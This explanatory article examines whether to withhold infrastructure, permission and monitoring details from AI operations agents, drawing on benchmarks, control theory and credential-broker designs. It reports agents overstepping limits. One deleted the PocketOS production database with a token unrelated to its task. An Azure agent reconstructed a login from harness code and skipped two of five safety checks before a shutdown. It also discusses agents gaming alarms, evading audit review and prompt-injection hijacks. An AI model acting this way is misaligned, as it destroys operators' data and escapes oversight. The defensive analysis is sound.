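# Withholding infrastructure, permission and monitoring details from AI agents that run computer systems

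## Operations agents and the details that can be withheld from them

An operations agent is an AI agent that uses tools to diagnose, change or repair running computer systems. Companies that run online services have long kept engineers on call to find and fix faults at any hour, and an operations agent takes over some or all of that work. It runs a language model in a loop. The model reads an alert, requests a log or a measurement, reads the result and makes further requests until it proposes a repair or carries one out.

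As it works, the agent learns the names of the system's parts, how they depend on each other, and the limits of its own account. It may also find signs of how people monitor it. Operators can withhold some of these details from the agent. Engineers have restricted what software may do for decades, but withholding information from software that has to reason its way to a repair is newer, and most of the evidence on it is indirect.

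### From alert to repair

Open-source tools for this work include K8sGPT, which scans a system and explains its faults in plain language, and HolmesGPT, which takes an alert and follows a runbook (a written procedure for a known kind of problem) to propose a cause. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) points out that neither comes with a controlled comparison against the same setup with the language model switched off. It is therefore hard to say how much the tools help, since a good result may only mean that the incident was easy.

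In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the whole job of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. They put the agent in charge of a live web application with simulated customers, injected around sixty faults over an hour, and started the agent afresh every two minutes with the alerts so far. They did not tell it when a fault had begun. Of its nineteen tools, ten only read things such as logs, source code and the map of which service calls which, one filed reports, and eight were for repairs, from restarting a program to building and deploying new code.

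The agent handled one fault in the test correctly. At minute 62, with four other faults active, the checkout service received a bad version label. The agent grouped the related alerts, named the service and the cause, and rolled checkout back to its previous version at minute 65. By minute 70, checkout was healthy again.

The best of the ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for sorting alerts and naming causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were still active. A fixed table of rules with no language model came second. The conditions were harsh, with about six faults active at any time and a budget of under $8 a run. Tian and colleagues cite successful mitigation in up to 78.5% of cases on SREGym, a benchmark that injects one fault at a time. But agents have little performance to spare when faults pile up, and any scheme that hides facts from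 them has to take that into account.

### A checkout service and one narrow role

In a simpler version of that incident, a shop updates its checkout service and payments start to fail. The new code looks for a setting under a new name, but the system still supplies it under the old one. Tian and colleagues include faults of this kind in their catalogue. An operations agent gets the alert.

The shop runs on a cluster, a group of machines that the widely used open-source system Kubernetes manages as one. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, compartments that can each have their own access rules, and the checkout program runs in one of them. A deployment in that namespace specifies which version of the program to run, how many copies to run and what settings to use. Passwords and keys are stored in separate objects called secrets. The checkout program writes a log as it runs, and one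 line records that a setting is missing.

The agent acts through a service account, an identity for software rather than for a person, and a role lists what that account may do. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, roles can only grant permissions, not deny them, so the account can do only what its roles allow. Here the agent's role lets it read logs and patch (edit) deployments in one namespace, but not read secrets or change roles. The cluster records the agent's requests in an audit log, which is separate from the program's own log. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, an audit log shows, among other things, who initiated an action, when, and from where.

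The harness is the software between the model and the cluster. It runs the model's tool calls, supplies credentials and applies policy. The model only produces text. When that text includes a request for a patch, the harness attaches the service account's credentials and sends the request to the cluster, which checks the account's role before acting on it.

The agent can fix the deployment by patching it to supply the setting under the new name or by going back to the old version. Neither requires a password. But the role allows more than it appears to. Anyone who can patch a deployment can make the program load a secret and print it to the logs, where anyone with log access can read it. A careful team would also check what each patch contains.

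### Three kinds of detail

Infrastructure details are the topology (which components connect to which), the components' names and the versions they run. An agent can't patch a checkout service without the deployment's name, and it would struggle to recognize that a rollback might help without knowing that a new version had just been deployed. It doesn't need the address of a payroll database in another namespace for this work.

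Permission details describe what the agent may do. The agent doesn't need to know in advance that secrets are off limits to complete the checkout repair, since it could request one and be refused. It is less clear whether it should have to find out that way, because each refused request takes time and can leave an audit log entry that looks much like an intruder's attempt to gain access.

Monitoring details cover how the agent itself is monitored: which of its calls the audit log records, who reviews them and how soon, and what triggers an alarm. They are easy to confuse with details of how the shop is monitored, some of which the agent needs for its work. For example, the agent can check whether its repair worked by using a rule that fires when more than 10% of checkout requests fail, so it needs that rule or something like it. A rule that pages the security team when the agent's account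 requests a secret doesn't help it fix checkout.

One line of text can reveal more than one kind of detail. When Kubernetes refuses a request, for example, the error message typically names the account, the type of object and the namespace, which gives the agent information about both permissions and infrastructure.

### Withholding a fact and denying authority

Tian and colleagues use both withholding and enforcement in the same benchmark. They inject some faults from a namespace that the agent cannot see, and they remove the injector's own logs and measurements from everything the agent can query. They withhold these details to keep the test fair, because an agent that saw the injector at work could skip the diagnosis. They also forbid the agent to delete the benchmark's namespace. A policy layer outside the model enforces this ban by checking the target of every change, so it blocks the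 deletion whatever the agent knows or intends.

Limiting what an agent can read also limits what it knows. An agent without permission to read secrets cannot learn a password unless it appears somewhere else. For other actions, permission and knowledge are separate. The checkout agent can know that roles exist and still be unable to change one. Under a badly written role, it could also have permission to delete a database that nobody had mentioned to it, and the database would be safe only until the agent came across its name.

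Discussions of agent safety in network and IT operations mostly concern what agents are allowed to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in this field, describes each level of autonomy by three things: the agent's read-only tools, the tools it can use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks and human approvals. None of the three separately covers what the agent knows. The read-only tools limit what it can look up, but it also learns from its prompt, the tool descriptions and error messages.

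The best-known operations incident involving an AI agent concerns the authority the agent was given. In December 2025, a cost-reporting service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down. The following February, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. The Decoder's account of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, says Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer.

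In its public reply, Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It says the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It also says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirms nor denies the deletion in its statement.

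The accounts disagree about whether to blame the AI, but they largely agree that somebody's role allowed more than it should have and that the agent inherited those permissions. Amazon's remedy included an enforced control, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use). It's hard to see how withholding details would have helped, because an agent ordered to change an environment has to know which one, and that name plus the power to delete was enough to cause the accident. Least privilege, the principle that an actor holds only the authority its task needs, would have helped. Neither side describes what Kiro knew about its own permissions, so we can't tell from the outage whether hiding them or spelling them out would have changed anything.

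### Why withhold anything, then?

If enforcement provides most of the protection, withholding details needs its own justification. The strongest is the risk that an attacker hijacks the agent. An operations agent reads tickets, runbooks, chat transcripts and log lines, and outsiders can get text into some of these. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes this as a confused-deputy problem, where an attacker tricks a program with legitimate privileges into misusing them. The attacker doesn't need to break into a tool, only to plant text that the agent will read before using one. Filters don't seem to solve this fully, since current classifiers could not detect manipulation that works through context in the experiments of *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026).

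Some hijacks will get through, so it matters what the agent can do and what information it can leak. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks on network-operations agents, recommends treating the model's output as a proposal and making validation at the point of execution the final safety boundary. This validation stops bad changes, but it does less to stop an agent from copying a password or a map of the network into a public ticket if writing tickets is part of its job. An agent can't leak a password it never had, and a separate service can add the password to a request after the request leaves the model. But leaving a fact out of the prompt achieves little if a hijacked agent can get it from one of its tools.

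Another argument for withholding details is that an agent that knows the checks can tailor its behaviour to them. Suppose the shop's alarm fires when more than 10% of checkout requests fail, and the agent's designers have rewarded it for keeping alarms quiet. It could bring failures down to 9% and stop. Similarly, an agent that knows which calls in the audit log a reviewer reads could, in principle, do its dubious work through the others. Tian and colleagues count any attempt to edit a benchmark rule as a violation and halve the score for it, even when their policy layer blocks the attempt. None of the ten methods attempted such an edit. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers weren't trying to provoke that behaviour and didn't vary whether monitoring was hidden.

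The last argument for withholding details is that irrelevant text may crowd out the line that matters, since everything the agent reads goes into the model's context, the text it works from at each step. Two methods tested in the same benchmark bear on this. One gave the model five short documents, each of at most 1,200 characters, alongside the alerts and its earlier incidents. The other let the model use the full set of tools freely. With the model Kimi K2.5, the first method located 39.8% of the faults and the second 7.9%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the first method had no advantage, locating 10.5% against 12.5%. The two methods differ in much besides the amount of text, and selecting documents for relevance is not the same as withholding them, so these results are at most evidence that less context may help some models.

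### The objection that agents guess

One objection to withholding details is that an agent that lacks a fact it needs may make a plausible guess and carry on instead of stopping to ask.

*ARGUS* (2026), which describes a diagnostic assistant for Kubernetes, argues that a language model without access to the live state of the system cannot tell the current incident from patterns in its training data. For example, checkout failures after a release have a few usual causes, and a model without logs will name one of them whether or not it applies. The assistant gives the model live data, and the paper reports reliable diagnoses across a range of faults, although the engineers who used the assistant kept questioning the fixes it recommended. The paper does not test the effect of withholding information, and cutting off all live data is a much broader restriction than hiding a password or a reviewer's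 name.

An agent with a wrong picture of the system can also do direct damage. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not reliably tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live system, including years of course data. AWS support helped him recover the data. The agent lacked an infrastructure detail that it badly needed, but narrower authority would also have prevented the loss. Grigorev wrote that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent make and execute changes from end to end.

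Withholding permission details is more likely to slow an agent down. In another run of the SRE-Marathon test, Claude Code faced the same type of fault as in the checkout rescue, a bad version label, and correctly identified the service. It then tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It reached the rollback at minute 52, two minutes before the test withdrew the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect. Telling it which patches the policy allowed might have spared it the rejected attempt, but Tian and colleagues did not run that comparison.

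## Which operations tasks require an agent to know its own limits

Whether a list of allowed patches would have saved Claude Code's repair depends partly on the kind of job. An agent can do some repairs without knowing anything about its own account, but it will get a job wrong if the job is partly about that account and the agent can't see it.

### Four jobs at the shop

If the checkout program hangs and has to be restarted, the agent needs the deployment's name, a tool that restarts it and a way to see whether payments go through afterwards. Kubernetes restarts a deployment by making a small patch to it, which the agent's role happens to allow, but the agent doesn't need to know that. If the role didn't allow the patch, the request would fail and the agent would pass the job to a person. Rolling back a bad release works in much the same way.

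An agent investigating a refused request needs to know its own permissions mainly when it made the request itself. If Kubernetes refuses the checkout program's request to read its settings, the agent has to look up checkout's role, and its own role hardly matters. If Kubernetes refuses the agent's own patch, the agent's role may not cover patches, the request may have gone to the wrong namespace, the credential may have expired, or a policy check may have rejected something in the patch. The agent should ask for access if its role doesn't cover patches, and rewrite the patch if a policy check rejected it. The error message usually narrows down the cause, but it won't show whether the account never had the permission or lost it recently, and a recent loss may be part of the incident. To find out, the agent has to see its own role and any recent changes to it.

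Next, the security team asks the agent which accounts can get at the secrets in the checkout namespace. The agent's own account can do so indirectly, because it has permission to patch the deployment. If the team has hidden the agent's role from it, the audit will probably miss this account, which an attacker would gain by hijacking the agent. The team could keep the role hidden and check the agent's account themselves, which is probably better anyway because an auditor shouldn't audit its own access.

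The last job is to find out why the cluster's audit log stopped recording at midnight and repair it. The narrow role in the example doesn't allow this, so the team would have to widen it first. The agent would then read the configuration that determines which calls the log records, including the agent's own, and where the records go. The agent's work would also go unrecorded while the log is down. If the cause is a full disk, the agent could free some space without seeing the recording rules, but it would need to read the rules to fix a mistake in them.

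This classification of tasks is based on reasoning about what each one involves, not on experimental results. The closest experiment varied something else.

### Must a good controller model what it controls?

A more general argument against withholding is that nothing can control a system well without a model of it. If that's true, and the model has to include the controller's own limits, then hiding an agent's permissions should make it worse at every job, including restarts.

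The classic version is a theorem that Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, meant to cover regulators of any kind, from control towers to brains. The system produces an event, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

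$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$, and the entropy is zero when the same outcome occurs every time. They also assume that the probabilities of the system's events stay fixed. They conclude that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event in the same way, and they call this pairing of events with responses a model.

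To prove this, suppose that when checkout hangs, a regulator sometimes restarts it and sometimes waits, with different outcomes. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy, so this regulator wasn't the best available. For each event, then, all the responses that a best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

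A script that restarts checkout when it hangs and otherwise does nothing would count as a model in this sense. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a script that does the same thing whatever happens would count too. A shop where checkout fails every time would also get a perfect score on the entropy measure. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural networks, partly because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

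*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker claim. It defines an agent as regulating well if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment together stay within a set of good states forever. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which update consistently as new sensor readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. They are about the environment even when the agent regulates itself, as when an animal keeps its body temperature steady. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect even a perfect self-regulator to have a model of itself.

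### What a general agent has to learn

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a much stronger result about agents that can reach many different goals. They assume a world with fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For every goal of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance, so $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short.

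Anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can work out how its world behaves. Take a rollback that works with some unknown probability. Offer the agent two ways to win over $n$ attempts: the rollback works at most $r$ times, or it works more than $r$ times. Then raise $r$ from zero. The value at which the agent switches sides is close to the typical number of successes, and dividing by $n$ gives the probability. The error is at most

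$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate. For a rollback that works 90% of the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.14 when $n$ is 11 and about 0.045 when $n$ is 101. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore carry more accurate information about their world, whether or not anybody built them to.

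In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that none of this holds for an agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its very next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In operations work, a single restart on request is about the closest example of this, while a long incident with several repairs is closer to the case the first theorem covers.

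They also tested the idea in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. So the result may hold under somewhat weaker assumptions, at least in very small worlds.

### From the world to the agent's own role

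In the setting of Richens and colleagues, a model of the environment largely includes the agent's own permissions, because it covers every action in every state, including actions that the cluster always refuses. If the cluster refuses every attempt to read a secret, the outcome is certain, so $P(1-P)$ is zero and so is the permitted error. The behaviour of an agent that met all the assumptions would therefore encode its permissions, at least as a list of actions that do nothing.

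The agent would know what happens when it tries an action, which is enough to plan a repair. But it wouldn't necessarily know which rule caused a refusal, and it would need to know that to audit roles. The assumption that the rules never change also excludes cases where a permission was recently removed.

The theorem as proved also assumes that the agent can move between all states, which isn't true in most operations work. An agent that can't change roles can't reach the states in which its role is different, and an agent that deletes a database with no backup can't get back to where it was. The theorem is about highly capable agents, and the agents in SRE-Marathon repaired very few faults in time, so it doesn't show that today's operations agents have accurate models of anything.

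The theoretical case is weakest for monitoring, because the agent usually can't see who reads its records. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of the world and act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. However, the extension depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent never sees. Cifuentes notes that when goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying state. "Payments go through again" is a goal that refers only to what the agent observes. A reviewer who reads the audit log the next day doesn't affect whether the agent achieves it, so the agent doesn't need a model of the reviewer to do the job perfectly well.

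In the proof for partly hidden worlds, the ideal agent makes one real decision and then moves at random until it succeeds. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success, as it does in a live outage.

The theory does apply to one choice that operations agents often make. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer, and should pick whichever is more likely to work. When the agent's role forbids a repair, that repair has no chance of succeeding, so the agent should go straight to a person. To do that, it needs to know whether it may make that repair, but it doesn't need to know the rest of its role.

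### Letting the harness hold the answer

The agent has to store that yes-or-no answer somewhere, but it doesn't have to be in the model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about the agent's policy, which maps histories and goals to actions. In an operations agent, the model and the harness produce the policy together, so the information could be entirely in the harness, and someone who studied only the agent's behaviour couldn't tell.

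Microsoft's operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, checks whether its account has the required role before it acts, according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. Customers choose between a read-only level and one that also allows changes. If the agent's account lacks the role, the agent asks an administrator for authorisation, uses that person's permissions for the one operation and then returns to its own account. A read-only agent would do this to scale up an application, for example. Microsoft attributes the check to "the agent" without specifying whether the model or the surrounding software performs it, so the example shows that a product can include such a check, but not that the model can work without knowing its own permissions.

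At the shop, the harness could compare each proposed patch with the role and return "this needs a person's approval" without showing the role to the model. It could also label each tool with the privilege it needs. This seems sufficient for restarts and rollbacks. In longer repairs, however, the model may build a plan around a step that the harness then blocks. The model also learns a little about its role from every reply, so it will soon work out the role if it asks often enough.

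This arrangement can't handle role audits unless the harness does them itself. The harness also has to be stored where the agent can't access it. Microsoft's account of a year of running the Azure agent in production describes an early test in which the agent's access token for GitHub, a site for storing code, expired. The agent read the harness's source code, which was on a disk it could access, and reconstructed the login procedure. It then got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for itself.

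### What agents do when the instruction leaves something out

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing these questions. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of DevOps tasks (DevOps combines writing software with running it), such as restarting a deployment, rolling back a release or silencing a known alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or a tool's known behaviour.

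For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and then varied it in three ways. They made the intended action less clear, over four levels. They made the target less certain, also over four levels, from a unique full name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. They also varied what they call the blast radius, by placing the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread. This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The versions of a task differ only in wording and share the same environment, tools and correct action.

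They ran the prompts through five configurations. Three used the open-source harness OpenCode, with the models Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The other two were Claude Code with Haiku and OpenAI's Codex harness with Codex-5.1-mini. Each agent worked in an isolated container, and nobody confirmed its actions. Light tools such as git were real, while heavier ones, including the Kubernetes command line, were imitations. A script compared the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent had done the intended thing without changing the wrong object or going beyond the scope of the task.

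The table gives shares of the runs in which the agent acted, at the two ends of each scale.

| What changed in the instruction | Safe success | Wrong target | Beyond scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named exactly → least certain | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action: explicit → vaguest | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius: contained → wide | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

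An agent that doesn't know which object the user means usually picks a plausible one and goes ahead. Ji and colleagues found in the logs that agents inferred a target from the surrounding files instead of confirming it. Uncertainty about the target slightly reduced the share of runs in which agents acted, from 70.9% to 59.5%. Agents acted almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as they did on contained systems (65.5%).

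The agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, depending on the configuration. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. The configuration with DeepSeek-v4 acted most often, in 83.0% of runs, and had the highest rates of safe successes and of both kinds of violation. A test that only counted completed tasks would have ranked it first.

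Agents that held back almost never refused outright. Some asked a question, and how often depended on both the model and the harness. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under its own harness and 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the Codex-5.1-mini gap, though they didn't test this. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not as the blast radius grew. They suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about, which danger alone doesn't provide.

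The results also suggest that restarts are not always easy. A restart requires little self-knowledge, but it can require an agent to know exactly what to restart. Agents went beyond scope in 59.8% of runs on the group of deployment tasks that includes restarts and rollbacks. For tasks involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, the figure was 77.2%, which the paper treats as a trend and not a precise estimate. For tasks with a single contained object, it was never above 37.6%.

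None of this measures the effect of hiding an agent's permissions. Ji and colleagues took their three axes from an access-control model by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which a decision depends on the action, the object, the environment and the subject (whoever makes the request). They varied the first three and held the subject fixed, so they never varied what the agent knew about its own account. Two of the three models were also small, and nobody was there to approve or stop an action, as somebody often would be on a live system.

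The study is still good evidence against hiding the identity of the target. It also raises doubt about telling agents everything about their powers in the hope that they will be careful, because these agents read plain signs that a mistake would spread and carried on as before. A warning about their own permissions might work better, but that would need a separate test.

### PocketOS and the missing safety checks

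A problem with an agent's own access led to a deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. In a press report collected in the AI Incident Database, the company's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found and used an access token unrelated to the task. A single call, which took nine seconds, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups.

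The token had what Crane calls "blanket authority" over Railway's interface. According to a blog entry on bubbles.town, it was originally created to add and remove web domains. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blames the agent, Railway's interface and the way the industry markets AI safety. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that Railway honoured the request because it was authenticated, and that the company has since recovered the data.

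Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as a case of underspecified instructions, because nothing in the instruction enforced the limit to staging. The case also resembles the shop's refused patch, since the agent's credentials didn't work and the sensible response was to find out why or to ask. An agent that knew its access ended at staging might have stopped there, but the published accounts don't establish what this one knew. The token's role is easier to judge. If the token could only have changed domains, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent believed, and if it hadn't been in a readable file, the agent couldn't have found it.

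The Microsoft agent's instructions stated its limits. It was to deallocate virtual machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware, only after completing five safety checks. On one occasion the logging service failed after the agent had completed three. According to Microsoft, the agent matched the situation to a past case in which deallocation had been safe and shut the machine down anyway. It had the authority to do so, and the approval policy did not intercept the route it took.

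Hiding the five checks would have made this worse, but stating them wasn't enough. The agent also needed to recognise that its permission depended on evidence it no longer had. Microsoft currently uses a cruder rule that lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. The company is also building a guard outside the agent's reasoning that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence for it is current. With two of the five checks missing, such a guard should hold the shutdown for review, even if the agent is sure it has seen this case before.

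## Abstraction layers that act for the agent

One way to keep details from an operations agent is to let other software do the steps that need them. For example, the agent can ask to roll back the checkout service, and that software finds the right deployment, supplies the credentials and makes the change. An interface that performs an operation while hiding how it is done is called an abstraction layer. Programmers have used such layers for more than fifty years, mostly for reasons that have little to do with security.

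### Information hiding and its leaks

Parnas (1972) argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that each part of a program should hide a design decision from all the others, a principle he called information hiding. He compared two designs for a small program that builds an alphabetical index. In the first, the parts shared the stored text directly, so a new way of packing characters into memory would have required changing every part. In the second, one part held the text and the others called it to get a particular character of a particular word, so the packing could change without affecting anything else.

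Parnas wanted programs that were easier to change, understand and divide among programmers. He wasn't protecting secrets from an adversary, and in principle a programmer could still read the code behind an interface. But he noticed how easily an interface reveals too much. One of his own specified the order of its results, which the rest of the program didn't need, and he called that a design error because it ruled out better versions later. Interfaces for agents can also reveal too much, through version numbers, namespaces and wordy error messages.

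In 2002 the software writer Joel Spolsky claimed that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky" (quoted in DaedTech's *Plugging Leaky Abstractions*), meaning that they never hide their internal details completely. *Leaky abstractions* (Willison, 2002) quotes his further point that people can deal with the leaks competently only by learning what the abstraction hides.

This is a nuisance for a programmer, but it is worse for an operations agent, which mostly works on systems that are already failing, where hidden details are most likely to matter. The agent can't learn those details if somebody has withheld them on purpose.

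### One rollback through a layer

Suppose the shop's team builds an operation called "roll back checkout". The agent sends the operation's name and the number of the alert that prompted it, but no namespace, version or credential.

The layer checks that this agent may roll back this service. It looks up where checkout runs, which version ran before the current one, whether that version was healthy, and whether anyone else is releasing a change. Then it makes the change through its own service account, waits for the old version to start, and monitors payments for several minutes. It then reports to the agent that checkout is back on its previous release and that failed payments have dropped from, say, 30% to 1%.

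The agent never sees the cluster's address, the namespace, or the layer's role and credentials. It does learn that checkout has an earlier release and that it is allowed to roll back to that release, because any interface that offers the rollback must reveal both facts.

The larger benefit is that the agent needs fewer permissions. Its original role let it patch the deployment and so, indirectly, read secrets. Moving the patch permission from the agent to the layer closes that route. If the agent keeps the permission, the layer is only a convenience, because a hijacked agent can bypass it. The team also loses some flexibility, since the agent could previously have kept the new release and supplied the missing setting under its new name, but now somebody would have to build an operation for that too.

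The layer's reply to the agent needs as much care as the change it makes. Parnas's index hid the timing of its sorting from other parts of the program, which is harmless for sorting, but an agent has to know when a repair has taken effect. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran ten combinations of model and harness on 20 repair tasks, for 3,000 trials in all, and the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but 672 of them failed. In 340 of those failures, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared itself finished. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left damage that needed clearing up. A reply that reported the state of live traffic might have caught some of these cases, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

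The layer should also check payments, not just the alert. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that a script that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in another benchmark, ITBench, by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. A "restart checkout" operation that returned "alert cleared" would give an agent the same false assurance.

A layer for repairs hides only part of the infrastructure, because agents do most of their reading before they change anything. In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only Kubernetes commands before their first change. More than 80% of their read-only commands either fetched descriptions of the system's objects or printed logs, and both are full of names. An agent that has done its own diagnosis therefore knows much of the topology by the time it asks for a rollback. To hide that as well, the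 team would need a second layer that answers questions such as "what changed in checkout today?" without handing over the raw data. This second layer would take much more work to build, and it could hide the clue needed to solve the incident.

### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Passwords and access tokens are the easiest details to withhold, because an agent doesn't need their values to reason about a fault. A credential broker is software that holds them and uses them on the agent's behalf. Microsoft has described one in some detail for its Azure SRE Agent, though its description isn't based on an outside test.

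Two early incidents, neither involving an attacker, shaped the design. In the first, described earlier, an access token had expired and the agent got itself new credentials. In the second, someone asked the agent to interpret a screenshot in an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free service on the public internet. The screenshot was a test image, but a real one could have contained a customer's data.

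At the time, the harness, the tools, the credentials and any code the model wrote all shared one machine. Microsoft split them up:

1. The agent's reasoning and the harness run in a trusted environment.
2. Tools, and any code that the model writes, run in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. It communicates with the trusted side only through a narrow set of structured requests.
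3. Everything leaving the virtual machine passes through a proxy, a relay that blocks any destination nobody has approved.

The agent can still install packages, inspect files and run whatever it likes inside the virtual machine. It can't read or alter the software that sets its policy and fetches its credentials, because that software is outside the virtual machine. The agent can try to send a picture to an outside service, but the request won't reach it.

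Tools still have to log in to services, but any program in the virtual machine could copy a real credential stored there. Blocking unknown destinations wouldn't be enough, because a thief could use a stolen GitHub token on GitHub itself, which the agent has to be able to reach. So when a tool asks for a credential in the usual way, it gets an opaque handle that works only at the proxy.

Each handle works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. The proxy checks all of this before putting a real, short-lived credential into the outgoing request. A handle for pushing a change to one code repository won't work on another, even one in the same organisation, and it won't work a second time. If a hijacked agent copied the handle into a public ticket, an outsider couldn't use it.

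A separate page of Microsoft's documentation is less clear about where the credential goes. In one passage, a credential service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches the token, so the tool's code never handles it. Only the second matches the handle design. In the first, hostile code in the tool's process might be able to read the token before it expires. The documentation also calls credential theft "structurally impossible", a strong claim given that it describes the design in two different ways.

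Even a perfect broker protects only the credential. The agent can still misuse any call the handle allows. A tool's output can also contain someone else's password as ordinary text, which is why Microsoft is piloting a filter for tool output.

The broker also has to identify who is making each request. Several people may share an agent, and some may lack authority that the agent has. A junior employee who can't roll back checkout could ask the agent to do it, which is the confused-deputy problem without an attacker. Microsoft's approach is to set the available tools, credentials and memory according to the caller's role before the model starts reasoning, so that the agent may have less authority than the caller but never more.

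### Proposing a change and committing it

A broker can confirm that a rollback request is genuine, but it can't assess whether the rollback is a good idea. Bilal and colleagues assign that decision to a gate between the tools that propose a change and the tools that execute it, which the agent cannot bypass. Help Net Security, reporting on the survey, calls this the propose-commit split.

The survey writes the gate as a function:

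$$g(a, E, \Pi, \mathcal{I}) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $a$ is the proposed change and $E$ is the record of tool calls and results that supports it. $\Pi$ is the policy, and $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of properties that must stay true, such as "at least two copies of checkout are running". The change goes ahead only if the function returns 1.

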